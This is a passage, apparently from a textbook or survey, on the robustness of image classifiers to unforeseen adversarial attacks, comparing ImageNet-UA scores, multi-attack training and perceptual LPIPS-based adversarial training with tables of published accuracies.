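To test classifiers against other kinds of perturbation, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. Its attacks include simulated fog and snow, warping, and changes to the compressed version of the image. In each case, an optimiser adjusts the details, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes, to cause as many errors as possible. The benchmark scores a classifier against attack $A$ at six sizes $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$ as

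$$100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Best}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the classifier's accuracies, and the denominator is the sum of the best accuracies that adversarial training against $A$ achieved. A score of 100 therefore means that the classifier does as well as if its makers had known the attack.

Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on photographs from 100 classes. Without adversarial training, the average score over six unforeseen attacks was 14.0. Training against $L_\infty$ perturbations with a budget of 4 raised it to 42.3. Increasing the budget to 32 raised the score against $L_\infty$ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1, but lowered the average for unforeseen attacks to 31.8. A developer who tested only against $L_\infty$ attacks would have seen steady improvement over most of this range while average protection against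 the unforeseen attacks got worse. The best $L_2$ training averaged 50.7 on unforeseen attacks, and training against both norms averaged 50.9 but took twice the computation.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) revised their paper in 2023 and rebuilt the benchmark with eight main attacks. The new score is simpler than the original and is the average accuracy over the eight attacks. The table also shows the lowest of the eight accuracies. All figures are percentages, and the $L_\infty$ attack has a budget of 4/255.

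| Classifier | No attack | $L_\infty$ attack | Average of eight | Lowest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, $L_\infty$ training | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, $L_2$ training | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| ViT-base, $L_\infty$ training | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
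| DINOv2, ordinary training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

Adversarial training helps a given network against unforeseen attacks, but much less than against the attack used in training. DINOv2, a large network trained on a huge set of unlabelled images, had the highest average score even though it had no adversarial training. Better general-purpose training can therefore help as much as a defence aimed at particular perturbations.

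The average is a generous score because it gives equal weight to each kind of attack, whereas an adversary would choose the kind that works best. A user could then count on only the lowest accuracy, which is 14.2% for DINOv2, and less if the adversary can pick a different attack for each image.

These attacks are also artificial. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses 12 attacks under three norms. It cites earlier evidence that, for networks trained from scratch, robustness to synthetic corruptions correlates only weakly with robustness to natural changes in the images.

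### Training against several kinds

The obvious remedy is to train against more kinds of attack. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) compared this with other defences on CIFAR-10. The table's last column gives the percentage of images that a classifier labels correctly under all four attacks.

| Training | No attack | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | Warping | Recolouring | All four |
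|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ only | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| $L_2$ only | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
| Worst of the four | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| Perceptual, own network | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| Perceptual, separate network | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

Training on whichever of the four attacks did the most damage to each image raised the combined accuracy from at most 4.0% to 21.4%. But compared with training against $L_\infty$ attacks alone, it nearly halved the accuracy against those attacks and took about four times as long. The gain did not extend far beyond the four attacks, as the accuracy was 1.1% against a new attack that Laidlaw and colleagues designed.

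Kaufmann and colleagues tested a more elaborate method, which learns what noise to add during training to make the model resist perturbations in several norms at once. It scored 51.1% on a CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark. In the text they compare this with a baseline of 21.4%, but in their tables plain $L_2$ training scores 45.8%, and plain training on a thousand times as many generated images scores about 51%. A simpler change, mixing other pictures into the training images, raised the score of $L_\infty$ training at 4/255 from 37.3% to 45.1%.

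### A distance closer to human perception

Laidlaw and colleagues instead looked for a distance that treats different kinds of perturbation alike. The distance they use, LPIPS, feeds both images into a neural network and compares its internal signals. If $\phi(x)$ lists those signals, suitably scaled, the distance is

$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2.$$

Perceptual adversarial training is ordinary adversarial training with this distance in place of the norm. The network that measures the distance can be the classifier itself or a separate one.

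To check the distance against human judgement, they showed people pairs of images and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three sizes each, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. The $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ norms assign very different sizes to warped, recoloured and compressed images that look about equally altered. A norm bound large enough to cover all of them would also allow other kinds of perturbation so severe that the classifier would learn poorly. The manufacturer with the oven has the same problem when one unit of distance means a trivial error in time but a serious one in temperature.

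On 100 classes of photographs, perceptual training gave 32.5% accuracy against five attacks combined, although it had used none of them. $L_2$ training gave 12.3% and $L_\infty$ training 0.5%. On unperturbed images, perceptual training gave 72.6% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for ordinary training.

Perceptual training had a smaller advantage when other researchers chose the attacks. In Laidlaw and colleagues' own test, its average accuracy against unseen attacks was 15 points higher than that of $L_2$ training. On the eight attacks of Kaufmann and colleagues, it scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best norm-based training. Adding a penalty for features that vary too much under perturbation raised the score to 29.5%.

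Perceptual training still requires a budget, now measured in LPIPS distance, and protects only partially within it. The strongest attack that Laidlaw and colleagues designed for this distance reduced their best classifier's accuracy on the photographs to 2.4%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a norm ball as an assumption about the adversary and "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". A learned distance comes closer to such a theory, but an adversary can search for inputs where it is inaccurate.

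Some attacks don't depend on the altered image looking like the original. A sticker on a road sign is plainly visible but doesn't change what the sign means to a driver, so a limit on visible change excludes this attack. An adversary can also tamper with the training data instead of the images the classifier later receives. Adversarial training may make a classifier stable under small changes to each image and still leave it vulnerable to a hidden trigger planted in its training set.
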